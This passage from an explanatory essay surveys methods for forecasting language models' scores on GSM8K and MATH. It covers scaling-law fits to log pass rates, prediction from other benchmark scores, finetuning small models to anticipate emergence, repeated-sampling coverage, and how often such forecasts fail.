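Accurately predicting the mean log pass rate is also not enough to predict the benchmark score, because two models can have the same mean log pass rate and different scores. A model that solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1% has an average pass rate of 25.5%. A model that solves both in about 7% of attempts has the same mean log pass rate, but its average is only about 7%. Grouping the problems by difficulty reduces the resulting error.

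OpenAI also found that the trend reversed on one task, Hindsight Neglect. Its earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well. The task came from a competition to find tasks that larger models do worse on. The report contains no advance prediction for GSM8K or MATH.

### Fitting GSM8K pass rates

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, applied a similar formula to GSM8K. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 randomly chosen problems. They measured the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, averaged it over the problems, and fitted

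$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}},$$

with separate constants for each $k$.

A test of the formula left out the model that used the most computation and predicted its result from the others. The error settled at about 10% once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's computation, whether the models had one attempt or a hundred. Predictions were unreliable when the fit included only models smaller than that.

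That 10% applies to the logarithm. The fitted constants give the largest Pythia a score of about 1.7% with one attempt, so a 10% error would put the prediction between about 1.1% and 2.5%. Both ends of that range are within one percentage point of 1.7%, but the highest prediction is more than double the lowest.

The formula is much less reliable for long extrapolations. For one attempt, the fitted $E_0$ is about 2, which implies that no amount of computation would raise these models' scores above $e^{-2}$, or 14%. A second formula, which treats parameters and training text separately, has a constant of 3.87 and implies a ceiling of 2%. Both formulas predicted the largest Pythia's score about equally well. Neither ceiling is a good guide to models in general, since the better-trained 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores 62.8% on GSM8K.

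Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with a third input, the probability a model gives to the written reference solutions. The constants in the formula using this input stayed stable even when they fitted it to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But a forecaster would first have to predict that probability for the future model.

### Using scores on other benchmarks

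Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, rather than training their own, and looked for a few underlying quantities that would explain the scores. Three accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first is close to a general average, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

If $S$ stands for a model's values on these three quantities, the method predicts its score on a new task as

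$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)}},$$

which is an S-shaped curve. Within one family, $S$ grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation, so Ruan and colleagues convert each model to the amount that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it.

They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then tested them on 30 larger ones. For GSM8K they fitted one curve for a plain prompt, another for chain-of-thought prompting, and a third for a vote over five chains of thought. They removed GSM8K from the input benchmarks so that it could not help predict itself. The published equations give these scores:

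| Training computation (operations) | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^21 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| 8.4 × 10^22 (Llama 2, 7 billion) | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| 8.4 × 10^23 (Llama 2, 70 billion) | 17% | 61% | 66% |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 38% | 92% | 95% |

Written steps make almost no difference in the first row and add more than 40 points in the third. Each curve is smooth, and together they match the earlier finding that chain-of-thought prompting helps only fairly capable models. For comparison, the largest Llama 2 scored 55.2% in the tests on fresh grade-school problems described earlier, but those tests used a different prompt.

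PaLM, which was not among the 77 models, allows another rough check. Its chain-of-thought score of 56.9% corresponds to about 7 × 10^23 operations on the Llama 2 scale. At that point the plain-prompt curve predicts 16%, and PaLM scored 17.9%. The method is less accurate in the other direction, since PaLM's plain-prompt score implies about 63% with chain of thought, which is six points too high.

Ruan and colleagues also published their equations in May 2024 and tested them on 20 new models that September. The forecasts were reasonable and more accurate than those based on computation alone, although the GSM8K predictions for plain prompts were somewhat inaccurate. Forecasts for MATH were also reasonable, but only when the fit included stronger models, because weak models scored too close to zero.

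The method's main drawback is that it predicts a model's GSM8K score from its scores on other tests, so forecasting how next year's models will do requires forecasting those scores first. It also needs results for each prompting method, because no one could tell from the curve for plain prompts that another prompt would do three times as well.

### Finetuning small models to see an ability coming

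Snell and colleagues asked the narrower question of when a model will start to do better than chance on a task that all current models fail. They noticed that finetuning lets weaker models beat chance, and that more finetuning data lets even weaker ones do so. By finetuning a small model on less and less data, they could estimate how strong a model must be to beat chance without finetuning.

They describe performance as flat up to a certain point and rising in a straight line after it:

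$$\text{performance} = A \max(E - L, 0) + B.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, and $E$ is the loss at which the ability appears. With $D$ finetuning examples, they model that point as

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

and then set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues tested the formula on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies of each model saved at different stages of training. They fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter copies, which scored below 3% on GSM8K, where always giving the most common answer scores 2.6%. They then checked the prediction against the larger models, and on all four of their tasks it was within 0.1 nats of the true point. Loss is measured in nats, and a reduction of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next word about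 10% more probability on average.

| Task | How far ahead the method worked, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K result is somewhat unreliable, because a prediction from slightly better models failed after one from weaker models had succeeded. The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous for large models. Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would start solving APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimate that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in model size. Nobody can check the prediction, because Meta never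 trained a Llama 2 that large.

This is still the only method here that predicts anything while scores are at chance. It predicts the point at which a score starts to rise but gives little information about how high the score will go.

### How often such predictions fail

The successes come from a few well-studied benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study that tested models on 46 tasks and found that only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a simple trend as the loss improved. On the others, scores fell, jumped, rose and then fell, or showed no clear pattern.

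Small changes to a test could also change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in one team's experiments and went up and down in another's, partly because one version offered fewer answer choices. The tasks that Lourie and colleagues discuss in detail are mostly multiple-choice or reading tests, so the 39% may not apply to math word problems. They note that better techniques might make more tasks predictable.

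Recent work has made the first stage, predicting the loss, more dependable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that models with as few as 4 million parameters follow a regular curve if researchers tune their training settings thoroughly. They could not find the curve with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need more tuning because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors still compound when researchers extend the curve to much larger models.

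Forecasts that infer ability from loss rely on a finding that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This finding holds only when the models are trained on the same text. Google changed the training text to make Minerva, which produced the largest measured gain on MATH, so this approach could not have predicted that gain.

### What a model can produce and what it can select

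A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions from Llama 3 models for each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems. Coverage, their term for the share of problems with at least one correct solution, was above 95% on both benchmarks.

| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, on MATH | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
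|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 79.8% | 95.3% |
| Right answer after selection by voting or a scoring model | 38.7% | 39.8% |

Increasing the number of attempts a hundredfold raised coverage by 15.5 points but raised the score by only about one point. The model could produce the right answer to nearly every problem but could not reliably identify it. The 2021 verifiers had a similar weakness, since their accuracy began to fall when they had more than about 400 attempts to choose from.

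Brown and colleagues fit coverage with

$$\text{coverage} = e^{a k^{-b}},$$

where $k$ is now the number of attempts and $a$ is negative. The two results in the table imply that $b$ is about 0.34, so $-\log(\text{coverage})$ falls by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in attempts. The fit is good for most models and tasks, though less exact than the formulas for loss.

High coverage can be misleading. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. Some of these successes are probably guesses, because grading checks only the final answer and many MATH answers are small whole numbers.

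Models also get better at selecting their own correct answers as training computation increases. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own answers to GSM8K and MATH problems and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the approved ones. For example, if three of a model's five answers are right and it approves three answers, two of which are right, accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%. Very small models gained nothing with nearly every method of judging, although they could solve some of the problems.

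When larger models explained their judgement and gave a score, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with training computation. Song and colleagues conjecture that this share is linear in the logarithm of computation. The quality of the judge also made a large difference. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen 2 model gained 0.6 points when it scored its own answers and 21.6 points when the largest one scored them.

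Since o1, developers have also raised scores by using more computation for reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. Coverage gives a rough idea of how much training could improve a model, because the model has to find a right answer occasionally before training can reward it, but it doesn't show how much training will improve it. The sampling curves come from models that do not learn from their attempts, and Ruan and colleagues tested only basic prompting and voting over a few samples. A forecaster would need separate curves for reinforcement learning and thinking time, fitted to models that already use them.

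### Applying these methods to the data of 2021

A better formula alone would not have corrected the projection for MATH. Fitting a power law to $-\log$ of the accuracy of the smallest and largest GPT-2 models implies that a score of 40% would require about 3 × 10^23 parameters. That is far fewer than the 10^35 from the straight-line fit, but still impractical.

The other methods would have needed more than a new formula:

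| Method | What it required | What it could have shown in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Log pass rates | Several similar models and many attempts per problem | How a larger GPT-3 would do with the same training and prompt |
| Scores on other benchmarks | Dozens of public models, tested with chain-of-thought prompts | Very little, as few such models or scores existed |
| Finetuning small models | Saved copies of a model and a training set | That prompting alone might soon work on GSM8K |
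| Repeated sampling | One model and many attempts | That models could produce more right answers than they gave on the first try |

Finetuning gave the best early evidence of coming progress on GSM8K. In October 2021, a finetuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 20.6% of the problems by writing out solutions. By the reasoning of Snell and colleagues, this suggested that a stronger model might do the same from a prompt. Most forecasters, unlike OpenAI, did not have the models to test this. The same approach would have been discouraging on MATH, because finetuned GPT-2 did worse when it wrote out its solutions.

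Sampling could also have shown that GPT-3 had unused potential. To learn how much a simple vote would add, someone had to try it.

None of these methods could have predicted the effect of mathematical text before anyone trained a model on it, but small trials would have helped a great deal. If Google had trained only the two smaller Minerva models, which scored 25.4% and 43.4% on MATH with voting, extending either a straight line or an S-shaped curve through those scores would have predicted 62% to 64% for a model with 540 billion parameters. The model of that size actually scored 50.3%, partly because it got much less of the extra training. The prediction would have been 12 to 14 points too high, an error about a third as large as that of the crowd's median forecast, but only people inside Google could have made it.
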